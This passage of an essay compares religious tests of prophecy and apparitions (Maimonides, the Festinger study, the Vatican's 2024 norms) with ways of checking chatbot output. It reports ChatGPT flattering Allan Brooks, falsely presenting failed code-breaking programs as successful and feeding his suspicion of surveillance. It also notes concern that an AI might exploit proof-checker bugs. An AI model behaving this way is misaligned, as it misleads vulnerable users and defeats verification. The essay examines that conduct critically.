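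Maimonides made a large exception for threats. If a prophet foretells famine or war and it does not come, the prophet may still be genuine, because God is merciful and the people may have repented. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, its people repented, and the city survived. Jonah thought he had failed, but on Maimonides's view he had not, as Jonathan Sacks explains in *Testing Prophecy*. God does not take back a promise of good, however, so a prophet "is tested only with respect to good matters", in the translation of *The Laws Of The Basic Principles Of The Torah (Chapter 10)*.

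This exception protects anyone who makes only threats. Promises are not entirely reliable tests either, since in Jeremiah 18 God warns that he may withdraw a promised good from a nation that turns to evil. Daat Emet, a secular critic of rabbinic tradition, lists the excuses that various sources allow for failed threats, failed promises to individuals and failed promises to the public, and concludes that nobody could ever test a prophet. This is a fair objection to accepting all the excuses together, but Maimonides did not accept them all. He held that a promise of good must come true if God tells a prophet to announce it to others, so promises of that kind can be tested.

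### Jeremiah and Hananiah

Maimonides found support for the distinction in a confrontation in Jerusalem around 593 BCE. The Babylonians had carried off the king of Judah, many of his people and some of the Temple's vessels. Jeremiah wore a wooden yoke to show that Judah must submit to Babylon. Another prophet, Hananiah, promised that the crisis would end within two years.

Jeremiah first replied "Amen" and said, in front of the priests and the crowd, that he hoped God would bring the vessels and the exiles home, as *How Do We Know a True Prophet?* recounts. He then pointed out that earlier prophets had foretold war, disaster and plague. *Distinguishing Between True and False Prophets* translates the passage where he says that when a prophet foretells peace, people will know God sent him once his words come true. The two years passed and the exiles did not return. A few years later the Babylonians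 destroyed the city.

Jeremiah may have meant that people should be slower to believe a prophet who tells them what they want to hear, which is a simpler idea than Maimonides's theory about God's promises. The same caution is useful when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

But the king could not wait two years to decide whether to rebel. *Prophecy and Legislation After Moses* calls the test impractical for this reason and gives another example, King Ahab, who had to choose between prophets who promised victory and Micaiah, who foretold defeat. The test works best when a decision can wait, or when the prophet also makes a prediction that people can check sooner.

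Jeremiah told Hananiah that he would die within the year, and the Book of Jeremiah records that Hananiah did. The notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10* mention a story from the Jerusalem Talmud in which Hananiah died on the last day of the year. He had told his family to hide his death until the new year, so that Jeremiah would look wrong.

### How a failed prediction survives

Vague wording can protect a prediction from being proved wrong. Isaiah told King Ahaz that his two enemies would fall before a certain child could tell good from bad, but nobody could say exactly when a child reaches that point. Believers can also move the date, though a failed date can still count against a claim, as it did with the alleged apparitions at Dozulé in France. Or they can reinterpret the prediction, as Nathan of Gaza did after Sabbatai Zevi converted to Islam.

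Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, tried the last two within days of each other in 1954. She believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. That night she sent the group into the backyard several times to meet saucers that never came. Early the next morning she wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group then announced that it would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope that the aliens would arrive late.

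According to the new message, the flood had not come because people had been good, the same reason given for Nineveh's survival. Under Maimonides's distinction between threats and promises, the flood was a threat, so its failure to come proved nothing, but the saucers were a promise, so their failure to come counted against the prophecy.

Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, had joined the group under cover. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that the committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts much more eagerly. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and change something to relieve the discomfort. It also popularized the idea that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent.

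Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the original study's main claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, Martin's leading follower, had published her prophecy in a UFO magazine and announced a book of her teachings. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken, one of the psychologists, noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

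The psychologists also influenced the group they claimed only to observe. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed the members to admit it and then walked out. He soon returned and said his doubts had gone. Martin brightened up and wrote the message about the light. Another member of the research team faked messages from extraterrestrials.

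The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spacecraft to pick her up physically, and she did not defend the prediction in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions did not lead to more recruiting and sometimes reduced it.

Kelly's evidence on the recruiting and on Riecken's interference is strong. His claim that Martin recanted is less convincing, because denying that she had ever expected a physical rescue is also a way of reinterpreting the prediction. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened afterwards. Gulyas also doubts that a flawed study weakens the theory of cognitive dissonance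 much. A reader commenting on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that the psychologists may be a better example of the theory than Martin was, since they saw their own prediction fail and then promoted it vigorously.

*When Prophecy Fails* no longer counts as proof that failed prophecies strengthen faith. Belief in Dorothy Martin's 1954 prediction seems to have ended fairly quickly after it failed, but her career continued. Under the name Sister Thedra, she attracted new followers who knew little or nothing about the failure. People can take warning from a failed prediction only if they hear about it, and when a chatbot persona spreads to a new user, that user sees no record of its earlier failures.

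### Allan Brooks's mathematics

Allan Brooks kept trying to check what ChatGPT told him. On May 6, 2025, after asking about pi, he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and the chatbot called this "incredibly insightful". They then developed a theory in which numbers change over time. The chatbot, which Brooks named Lawrence, called the theory chronoarithmics.

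Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, traces how the claims grew. ChatGPT first suggested applying the theory to the knapsack problem, which asks how to pack the most valuable load into a limited space. By May 8 it was telling Brooks he had something worth patenting. A week later the theory was supposed to have broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and eventually to have decoded a message from aliens.

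Brooks asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*, a syndicated New York Times report. He also ran programs that ChatGPT wrote, but he could not read the code. The early programs were real attempts to crack encryption. When they made little headway, ChatGPT falsely presented them as successful. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the work for the newspaper and found that it blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings. He added that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

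On May 15 Brooks began writing to government agencies and cryptographers. One expert replied with puzzles for him to crack. This was an excellent test, because someone who can break a code can read a message that a stranger has encrypted, and the stranger can check the answer at once. The expert soon stopped replying, and hardly anyone else answered. ChatGPT told Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him and that people were silent because his findings were so serious, which made the silence seem to confirm his theory.

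Brooks then tried Google's Gemini. He first asked a leading question, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically. On May 24 he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up.

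Gemini was right, but it had judged the odds from a description without testing the mathematics, and its answer depended on how Brooks put the question. The New York Times later gave parts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. A second chatbot is therefore a useful check mainly if it has not seen the flattering conversation, and even then its opinion is weaker evidence than a solved puzzle.

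### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Eighteen months later, an AI did help make a historic mathematical discovery. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any large number with the smallest possible margin of error. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

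On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The proof itself was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and how persuasive the proof sounds has no effect on the result.

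The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recommended nine days earlier on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. *The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.* Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof existed.
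2. *The code must compile.* Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. *The code must prove that statement, and not merely a similar one.* Two independent tools compared the statements and found that they matched.
4. *The proof must be valid, and must not exploit a bug in the software.* Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

The last test matters because people found bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and some worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the worry as theoretical so far. Mathematicians guard against such exploits by running a proof through checkers that different people wrote, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Brooks's 50 questions lacked this independence because they all went to one chatbot.

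Sutherland (2026) and Rubinstein (2026) published their own detailed checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, respectively. Both used Claude Code, another Anthropic product, to run the checks, but the results came from the proof checkers rather than Claude, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the work. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers the next day.

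Nobody therefore had to read 17 million lines or trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, which stood to gain from the publicity. In the Riemann case, other people had fixed the question in advance, and software that the claimant did not control checked the answer. Those two facts distinguish it from Brooks's case more than understanding does, since Brooks could not read his code either.

### What a formal proof settles

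A formal proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote in the formal language. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results that came with code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem (quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the code proved more than it did.

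The explanation that comes with a formal proof can also be wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper showing that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow did not match the written proof beside it, so the Lean check did not support the written argument. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with no written proof, and people are still working out why the argument succeeds. Rubinstein's guide to it had reached 265 pages by November 22 and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

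### Where checking the content works for AI

Checking the content is the strongest safeguard for AI output that makes a prediction, gives a calculation or offers a proof. Chatbots have no life to examine or reputation to lose, but this check requires neither. Persuasive wording does not affect a proof checker's result, and a saved transcript makes it harder to change a prediction afterwards. Checking has also become more necessary because chatbots now make historic discoveries. In 2025 they did not, which was part of why people could dismiss Brooks's theory. Now, when an amateur gets a surprising result from a chatbot, people should ask for something they can check, which the chatbot can often help to write, instead of dismissing the result.

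But the check applies only when a message makes a testable claim. No experiment or proof can establish that a user has a divine calling, that a dream means forgiveness, or that a person ought to leave a marriage. Such messages haven't failed the check either, so it gives no reason to reject them.

Some messages mix the two kinds of claim. ChatGPT made Michael Lines a specific promise, that Jesus would come to him face to face, and it failed. Under Deuteronomy's rule, that failure was enough to reject the message. The conversation went on anyway, which is a reason to decide beforehand what a failure will mean.

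The rule about signs that come true is just as useful for judging a successful AI. Suppose Claude, after helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, told a user that God had chosen them. The proof would be no evidence that God had done so. Even another mathematical claim would need its own proof, though a good record might make it more worth checking. In Brooks's case, the packing problem made the code-breaking seem more credible, which in turn made the message from aliens seem more credible, although nobody had established any of them.

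## Investigating the person, the message and the effects

When someone claims that Mary appeared to a young farmer on a rock, investigators can find out whether the farmer is honest, whether the message fits what the Church already teaches, and what has happened to the people who believed it. They can't verify the apparition itself the way a proof checker verifies a proof. The Catholic Church has the most detailed procedure for these investigations. It ends in one of six verdicts, none of which is a declaration that God sent the message.

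### Gerson, Lambertini and private revelation

In 1415, while the Council of Constance was considering the visions of Bridget of Sweden, Jean Gerson, the chancellor of the University of Paris, wrote a short treatise on testing spirits. He summarized his method in a line of Latin verse. An investigator should ask who received the revelation, what it contains, why it came, whom the visionary has told, how the visionary lives, and where the message came from. Ordinary enquiries can help answer the first five questions, and those answers are evidence about the sixth.

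Prospero Lambertini, an Italian canon lawyer and later Pope Benedict XIV, spent about twenty years as the official who argued against proposed saints. In the 1730s he published an enormous treatise on how the Church makes them. He held that even a revelation the Church has approved deserves only ordinary human belief, as something probable. A Catholic with good reasons may decline to believe it.

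Catholics can take this view because they distinguish two kinds of revelation. Public revelation, which God disclosed in Christ and the apostles handed on, is complete, and Catholics must believe it. Anything later is private revelation, which may help people live by the public kind but cannot add to it or correct it. In 2010 Benedict XVI called an approved private revelation "a help which is proffered", which nobody is obliged to use. Like the rabbis' rule about heavenly voices, this distinction limits the damage if the Church approves something false, because no vision can change its doctrine.

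Bishops have not always been so restrained. In 1851 the bishop of Grenoble announced that the faithful had grounds for believing in the apparition at La Salette as "indubitable and certain". In 1953 the bishops of Sicily declared that nobody could doubt the tears of an image of Mary in Syracuse. The following year, Rome said it had not yet made any decision about the tears.

In 1978, Paul VI approved rules for judging reported apparitions, which allowed a bishop to declare an event supernatural. Rome sent the rules only to bishops and did not publish them until 2011 (Pietras, 2025, *The Role of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith*). The drafters already worried that news of apparitions travelled too fast and that modern scientific standards made a quick verdict almost impossible. They wanted devotion to develop in communion with the Church and bear fruit, so that the Church could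 later recognize the true nature of the events, according to the Latin text quoted in *Profili critici della nuova normativa della Chiesa cattolica sui presunti fenomeni soprannaturali* (Dentilli, 2026).

Fruits are the observable effects of a claimed revelation on the conduct of the recipient and the followers. In 1978, the Catholic Church treated good fruits as evidence of where a message came from, but it has since largely stopped doing so.

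### Why Rome changed the rules

New rules from the Vatican's doctrine office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, took effect on May 19, 2024. In the introduction to these *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena* (2024), the office's head, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, explained that the old system had hardly worked. Everybody expected the Church to declare whether an event was supernatural, and it had officially resolved no more than six cases since 1950.

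Fernández also described a dispute that took about seventy years to end, without naming the place. The dates fit the alleged apparitions of "The Lady of All Nations" in Amsterdam. A bishop ruled in 1956 that the events were not supernatural, and Rome approved his decision the next year. Rome reached the same conclusion itself in 1974. In 1996 the local bishop recognized the devotion anyway, and in 2002 another bishop there declared the apparitions supernatural, after which the devotion spread to other countries. In 2020 a third bishop restored the negative verdict at Rome's request. The 1974 vote had been unanimous, but Rome did not publish the details until July 2024, according to The Pillar's *What’s the Vatican saying about alleged apparitions?*

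Secrecy had caused trouble in other cases too. When bishops asked for permission to approve an apparition, Rome sometimes granted it on condition that they did not mention Rome in the announcement. Bishops elsewhere, whose own parishioners were following the same visionary, then wrote to Rome to ask for its opinion.

Fernández gave several reasons why the new rules dropped the declaration of supernatural origin, rather than keeping it and making the process faster and more open. Once the Church declares that a message came from heaven, people treat it like the Bible, and some value it above the Gospel. The prospect of a declaration brings "high expectations, anxieties, and even pressures". A later bishop may also have to retract the declaration, as happened in Amsterdam.

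The Vatican's doctrine chief told a Spanish newspaper that a ruling that an apparition is supernatural "does not seem necessary", since Catholics would still be free to disbelieve it. McLellan's *Vatican approval of apparitions would now be 'exceptional,' doctrine chief says* quotes him as saying that "the analysis becomes easier" without the burden of making such a ruling. The pope can still authorize one as an exception.

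Teresa of Avila's confessor had reasoned in much the same way. A bishop mostly needs to decide whether to allow a pilgrimage, and he can often do that without knowing whether Mary appeared.

### The inquiry

A case begins when a bishop hears a report with at least the "semblance of truth". If the people directly involved can easily contain the matter and nobody seems to be in danger, he consults Rome and then only monitors it. If new devotions develop around the event, he has a serious duty to open a full investigation.

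During the investigation, the bishop must not publicly favour the event or have any personal connection with it. He may act against it, for example by stopping the spread of sensational material or locking away a statue said to weep. This is sensible, because if he praised the visionary early on, believers would have less reason to wait for the result, and he would be embarrassed to reach a negative one.

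The bishop appoints a commission with at least one theologian, one canon lawyer and one expert suited to the event, such as a psychiatrist for visions or a haematologist for blood. No member may be involved, directly or indirectly, with the people or events in the case. The members swear an oath of secrecy, and a notary records the evidence.

The commission questions eyewitnesses as soon as possible, before their memories fade or they have had much time to compare stories. The people at the centre of the case give sworn statements in front of at least some of the commission's members. Experts examine any writings, photographs and recordings, and a laboratory may test organic material. A confessor must not reveal anything from confession, and a spiritual director may testify only with the visionary's written permission, so the commission may never hear from the person who knows the visionary's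 inner life best.

The bishop and the commission then weigh the evidence against ten criteria. Four count in favour of the event:

- The people involved are credible, mentally balanced, honest, humble and habitually obedient to Church authority.
- The message agrees with Catholic doctrine.
- The event was unpredictable, so that it was evidently not the initiative of the people involved.
- It has produced fruits such as prayer, conversions, religious vocations and acts of charity.

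Six count against it:

- There may be a manifest error about the event.
- The message may contain doctrinal errors, including ones that an honest recipient added without noticing.
- It has encouraged a sectarian spirit that divides the Church.
- Somebody is openly seeking profit, power, fame or another personal advantage from it.
- The recipient or the followers committed gravely immoral acts at around the same time.
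- Mental illness or collective hysteria may have influenced what happened.

A separate article treats the use of supposed mystical experiences to control or abuse people as especially grave.

The criteria apply cumulatively, so a bishop should not approve an event just because it does very well on one. They have no fixed weights, which leaves him considerable discretion. Even outstanding holiness is not enough for approval. In the decree that praised the heroic virtue of the Italian mystic Gemma Galgani, the Church expressly passed no judgement on her supernatural gifts.

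Ten criteria also provide fewer than ten independent checks, because the same witnesses may supply the evidence for a visionary's honesty, humility and good influence. If those witnesses adore her, they may be wrong about all three. Laboratory results and bank records are more valuable because they do not depend on what anyone thinks of her.

### The six verdicts

The bishop proposes one of six verdicts to Rome.

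| Verdict | When it applies | What the bishop does |
|---|---|---|
| *Nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way") | There are many signs of the Holy Spirit's action around the event, and no serious problem has appeared so far | May promote it, including through pilgrimages |
| *Prae oculis habeatur* ("keep it in view") | There are important good signs, with some confusion or risk | Talks to the recipients and corrects the doctrine if necessary |
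| *Curatur* ("it is being looked after") | There are significant problems, but the devotion is widespread and has verifiable fruits | Does not ban or encourage it, and steers people towards other devotions |
| *Sub mandato* ("under a mandate") | The event itself has much good in it, but a person or group is misusing it | Takes charge of the place, or a delegate does |
| *Prohibetur et obstruatur* ("forbidden and blocked") | There is some good, but the risks are very serious | Forbids people to follow it and explains why |
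| *Declaratio de non supernaturalitate* ("declaration that it is not supernatural") | Concrete and proven facts show that the event was not supernatural | Says so publicly |

The Dicastery in Rome reads the file and confirms or rejects the proposal. In rare cases it starts its own new examination. The bishop then announces the result "in agreement with the Dicastery" and must make sure that nobody takes any of the verdicts to mean that the event was supernatural. Whatever the outcome, he keeps watching the event and the people involved. A *nihil obstat* covers only what investigators have found "at least so far", and the Dicastery may intervene again.

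The second, third and fourth verdicts are probably the most useful part of the reform. *Sub mandato*, for example, lets a bishop act against a swindler without closing a harmless shrine. If he could only approve or condemn the devotion, he would have to endorse the swindler along with the shrine, or close the shrine to stop the swindler.

### Rulings since 2024

Dentilli reports that Rome had published decisions in twelve cases by January 2026, and that Fernández said it had handled others more privately. The twelve published in those twenty months are twice as many as in the previous seven decades, but the figures are not quite comparable, because the new procedure usually leaves out the hardest question, whether the events were supernatural.

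The first rulings, in the summer of 2024, had different outcomes. In Trevignano Romano, a lakeside town near Rome, Gisella Cardia had reported a statue that wept blood and apparitions of Mary, Jesus and God the Father. Her bishop had rejected these claims in March, before the new rules, and Rome upheld his decision. In northern Italy, Pierina Gilli had reported apparitions of Mary between 1947 and 1966. Her case received a *nihil obstat*, but Rome clarified some passages about Mary's role that readers could easily misunderstand.

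The farmer on the rock was Cosimo Fragomeni, from Calabria in southern Italy, who reported seeing Mary there in 1968 and built a small chapel. The place is now a diocesan shrine that attracts many sick people. The Pillar reports that Rome agreed to a *nihil obstat* "without making any judgment" on whether anything supernatural had happened.

The most contested ruling concerns Medjugorje, a village in Bosnia and Herzegovina where several people have reported apparitions of Mary since June 1981. The Vatican granted a *nihil obstat* in September 2024. It judged most of the messages edifying but asked people to call them "alleged messages".

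The Catholic Herald's *Report claims Vatican firmly voted against Medjugorje in 2016* says that two diocesan inquiries in the 1980s could not establish that the Medjugorje apparitions were supernatural. The second inquiry found inaccuracies in the visionaries' diaries, and the local bishop concluded that the apparitions were false. A Vatican commission that finished in 2014 was reportedly favourable towards the first seven apparitions and divided over the rest.

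In August 2026 David Murgia, an Italian journalist, reported that members of the doctrine office had voted secretly in 2016 on whether the Medjugorje events had a supernatural origin. By his account, twenty-one rejected a supernatural origin, nine accepted one, and three thought the evidence insufficient. Catholic Culture's *CDF members, in 2016, voted against supernatural origin of Medjugorje events* notes that Murgia did not name a source, so the figures need some caution.

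Even if they are right, the *nihil obstat* leaves the origin of the apparitions open, so it does not contradict the vote. But Rome would then have encouraged devotion to a place even though nearly two-thirds of its own voting members believed the apparitions there were not supernatural.

The Catholic Herald suspects that popularity decided the matter. Popularity is not one of the ten criteria, but it can affect the fruits. A shrine with a million visitors will produce more conversions than one with a thousand, even if each visitor is no more likely to convert. Many of the same people might have had a similar experience at another shrine. The number of conversions is therefore weak evidence unless investigators compare it with the number of visitors and also count the people who left disappointed or harmed.

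### Criticism of the new system

Dentilli, an Italian legal scholar, objects that the Church no longer rules on whether the reported facts are true. The commission still examines them, but a *nihil obstat* does not tell Catholics what the commission concluded. They may learn that a shrine is a good place to pray, but not whether Mary appeared there.

Dentilli also thinks that Rome has misunderstood the standard of proof. Church judges work with moral certainty, which Pius XII explained in 1942 as the absence of any reasonable doubt. This standard leaves open the bare possibility of error. If Rome refuses to declare any event supernatural because a later bishop might reverse the decision, it is in effect asking for absolute certainty, which no court can reach.

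The reversals in Amsterdam show that at least one of the bishops judged badly, but Dentilli is right that they do not show that sound judgement is impossible. Still, a court has to decide whether the accused is guilty, whereas a bishop can usually run a shrine without deciding what happened there. Leaving the question open is reasonable when the evidence is poor and nothing practical depends on the answer.

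The new verdict has not prevented misunderstanding either. Dentilli found a 2025 book that described the Medjugorje messages as officially approved by the Church, the kind of confusion the reform was supposed to end.

Critics and supporters agree that the reform moved power to Rome. Dentilli suspects this was its main purpose. Pietras, a Polish canon lawyer, also calls it centralization but thinks it lets the Church react faster to problems. The Holy See Press Office (2024) defended the change on the grounds that rulings in recent decades had contradicted each other and that such events cannot be kept local. The Amsterdam case supports that argument, since the devotion reached other countries after one bishop's decision.

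### Dozulé

Madeleine Aumont, a mother of five in the Normandy village of Dozulé, said she saw Jesus 49 times between 1972 and 1978. Her parish priest and other parishioners were often there, according to The Catholic Herald's *The Vatican formally rules on the apparitions at Dozulé* (2026). The messages included a conventional call to repent and a request that the Church build an illuminated cross 738 metres high, more than twice the height of the Eiffel Tower.

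In November 2025 Rome authorized the local bishop to declare that the apparitions were not supernatural. Fernández set out the reasons in *The Only Cross of Salvation*, a letter from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Most of his objections correspond to the criteria, although he did not go through them one by one.

Doctrinal error was the most serious problem. According to the messages, the cross would "take away all sin", and everyone who came to repent at its foot would be saved. Catholics believe that forgiveness comes from Christ, and that they receive it through the sacraments. Fernández also objected to messages that compared the cross with Jerusalem, where Jesus died. He wrote that the Cross "does not need 738 meters of steel or concrete", and thought that such a huge monument could lead people to treat an object as a guarantee of salvation.

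In May 1974 a message told the Church to build the cross and a shrine before the end of 1975, "for it will be the last Holy Year". The Church was celebrating another Holy Year when the letter came out. Manifest error is the nearest of the ten criteria, but it refers to mistakes about the event itself, so Deuteronomy's rule about failed predictions fits better.

*A sectarian spirit.* In 1985 Jean Badré, then the bishop, complained of "fanatical propaganda" and of followers who condemned anyone who did not accept the message. He also complained that people were collecting money without his permission. Such collections show disregard for his authority, but not that anyone sought personal profit.

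*Words that "cannot be refuted".* A message in November 1974 said that the only visible sign would be the attitude and words of God's servant, and that nobody could refute these words because they were God's. This claim is purely self-certifying, because it rules out any other sign just when a cautious person would ask for one. The message added that if nobody built the cross, God would make it appear, but by then there would be "no more time", so anyone who waited for proof would get it too late.

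None of the ten criteria directly covers self-certifying claims. The closest are humility and sound doctrine, since anyone who says a private revelation may not be questioned is giving it the standing of a public one. Fernández answered the claim on those grounds, writing that no private revelation can bind a believer's conscience.

The claim was rejected despite its good effects. Pilgrims still pray at Dozulé every day, beside a cross 7.38 metres high, a hundredth of the height requested. Fernández accepted that spiritual fruits may accompany such events, but did not think they could make up for false teaching about salvation.

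The choice of verdict is harder to defend. Under the 2024 norms, a declaration that an event was not supernatural needs concrete and proven facts, such as a visionary's confession or evidence of fabrication. Fernández had written in the introduction that such a declaration requires objective signs of manipulation. In his letter about Dozulé, he mentions none and does not accuse Aumont of lying. The failed date is a concrete fact, and the doctrinal errors are a strong reason for Catholics to reject the messages. But the norms also allow for an honest recipient who unknowingly adds errors to a real revelation. *Prohibetur et obstruatur*, which forbids a devotion without ruling on its origin, would have matched the published evidence better.

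### Applying the criteria to a chatbot

The norms list "writings or messages" among the things a bishop may have to investigate, though they do not mention AI. A commission could therefore question a Catholic who announced that Mary was speaking through a chatbot.

Pope Leo XIV has since addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal papal letter, called *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on May 15, 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The criteria for apparitions also largely concern persons, so some of them work poorly when the source is software.

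**Character and humility.** A visionary's honesty matters because the commission often has little except her testimony. If Aumont had made up her visions, there would have been nothing left to explain. A chatbot user, by contrast, has a transcript that others can read. Allan Brooks may have been completely honest, but that doesn't affect whether his mathematics was right.

The model has no conduct outside the text it produces, and it can write humbly whenever a user or company tells it to. Its test results are a better guide because they give a particular version something like a track record. An investigator can also ask how the company that made it trained it and which answers were rewarded, such as those users gave a thumbs-up.

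**Sound doctrine.** A language model is trained on a great deal of Catholic teaching and can easily write a message that agrees with all of it. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence for a message, though a contradiction still counts against it. For a claim about mathematics or medicine, established knowledge can serve as the standard instead of doctrine, although a real discovery may contradict some of that knowledge.

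**Unpredictability.** This criterion fails almost completely for chatbots. It is meant to show that nobody involved brought the event about, but a chatbot produces text because somebody has typed something. Chatbots also normally generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. This makes surprising answers routine, though users often feel that a message came out of nowhere.

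**Errors and human additions.** The norms allow for visionaries unknowingly mixing their own ideas into a message. Nobody else can separate those ideas from the rest of a vision. A chatbot's transcript shows who introduced each idea, so this check works much better for chatbots than for apparitions.

**Mental illness.** This criterion applies to the user. Michael Lines's mania, for example, came before the conversations in his lawsuit, and a psychiatrist would want to know that. Illness makes a person more likely to misjudge a message, but it does not make the message false, since someone in a manic episode can still produce a valid proof.

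**Profit, power and fame.** A user who sells courses on the strength of an "awakened" AI persona deserves the same suspicion as a visionary who sells holy water. The company that runs the chatbot also has a motive, because it earns money when people keep using its product. That is a reason to distrust chatbots' praise in general. But the company earns the same subscription whether an answer is true or false, so its profits cannot help anyone tell which answers are true.

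**Immoral acts, division and control.** An investigator can ask what the chatbot has urged people to do and whether they have done it. It is a bad sign if a persona tells someone to keep secrets from relatives, or treats the relatives' worry as confirmation, much as ChatGPT did with Lines. A person may also use the chatbot to control others by claiming to be its only interpreter. The norms treat this abuse as especially grave, and an investigator can recognize it without deciding whether the machine is inspired.

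The test of **fruits** carries over well if people use it as Rome does now, not as the drafters of 1978 hoped to. Suppose a man stops drinking because a chatbot tells him that an angel is watching over him. His sobriety is good, and a reason not to interfere clumsily. But it is little evidence of an angel, because believing a false message could have had the same effect. Bad effects are more useful. If the man stops sleeping, gives away his savings or drops his friends, someone should step in, even if nobody can refute the message.

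The norms look for "abundant and constant" fruits, though, and these take time to appear. Lines went from doubt to crisis within four weeks. Users are also poor judges of their own case, since mania can feel wonderful. The people who live or work with them will often notice a change first.

Some of the procedure also applies to AI output. Friends can avoid endorsing a message while they look into it, as a bishop must. They can save the transcript at once, which is easier than collecting sworn statements. They can then show it to somebody who knows the subject and has no stake in the answer.

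A confession is less useful as evidence when it comes from a chatbot. The norms give a visionary's admission of lying as an example of proof that an event was not supernatural. ChatGPT confessed to Brooks only after he had pressed it with another chatbot's objections. A model that retracts claims when pressed might just as easily retract a correct one, so although Brooks's theory was worthless, the confession did not prove it.

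The graded verdicts may be the easiest part to borrow. A family or the moderators of a forum could use much the same scale:

- If a poem comforts someone and makes no demands, they can leave it alone.
- If a helpful text contains a false claim, they can keep it and add a correction.
- If many members are attached to a persona that talks nonsense, they can stop promoting it and suggest something better, since a sudden ban might drive people away.
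- If somebody is making money from a harmless text, they can deal with that person and leave the text alone.
- If a persona tells people to stop taking their medication, they can ban it without debating where its messages come from.
- If a test has shown that a claim is false, they can say so plainly.

Anyone who makes such a decision has to keep watching, as a bishop does, because the company may replace the model and the user may take the conversation in a new direction.

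No commission of experts could examine more than a tiny fraction of what chatbots produce. The norms set priorities sensibly by having a bishop take no further action while a matter stays contained and endangers nobody. Most chatbot revelations probably belong in that category, because they involve one person who finds a text moving and then carries on as before. A fuller inquiry is worthwhile when the messages attract followers or money, or begin to include commands.

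## Testing an insight with other people

A Catholic bishop's office gives him the authority to investigate a visionary, but the early Quakers had no bishops or clergy. George Fox and the preachers who joined him in the north of England in the early 1650s taught that Christ was already present as a light in each person's conscience. Anyone, even a farmer or a servant, might have a leading, or call from God, and nobody held an office with the authority to overrule it.

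Quakers' opponents regularly called them Ranters, a name for people who claimed that the Spirit led them and that they could therefore do no wrong. Gwyn (2008), in *James Nayler and the Lamb's War*, doubts that the Ranters were ever an organized sect, but the accusation was dangerous because Ranters used much the same religious language as Quakers. Quakers needed a way to show that they were different, and to be sure of it themselves.

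### James Nayler at Bristol

James Nayler, a Yorkshire farmer who had served more than eight years in Parliament's army, was ploughing when he felt God call him away from home. He began preparing to leave but lost his nerve, then fell ill, which he attributed to God's anger. After he recovered, he walked a friend to his gate one day and kept going, in an old suit and with no money, without saying goodbye to his wife and children.

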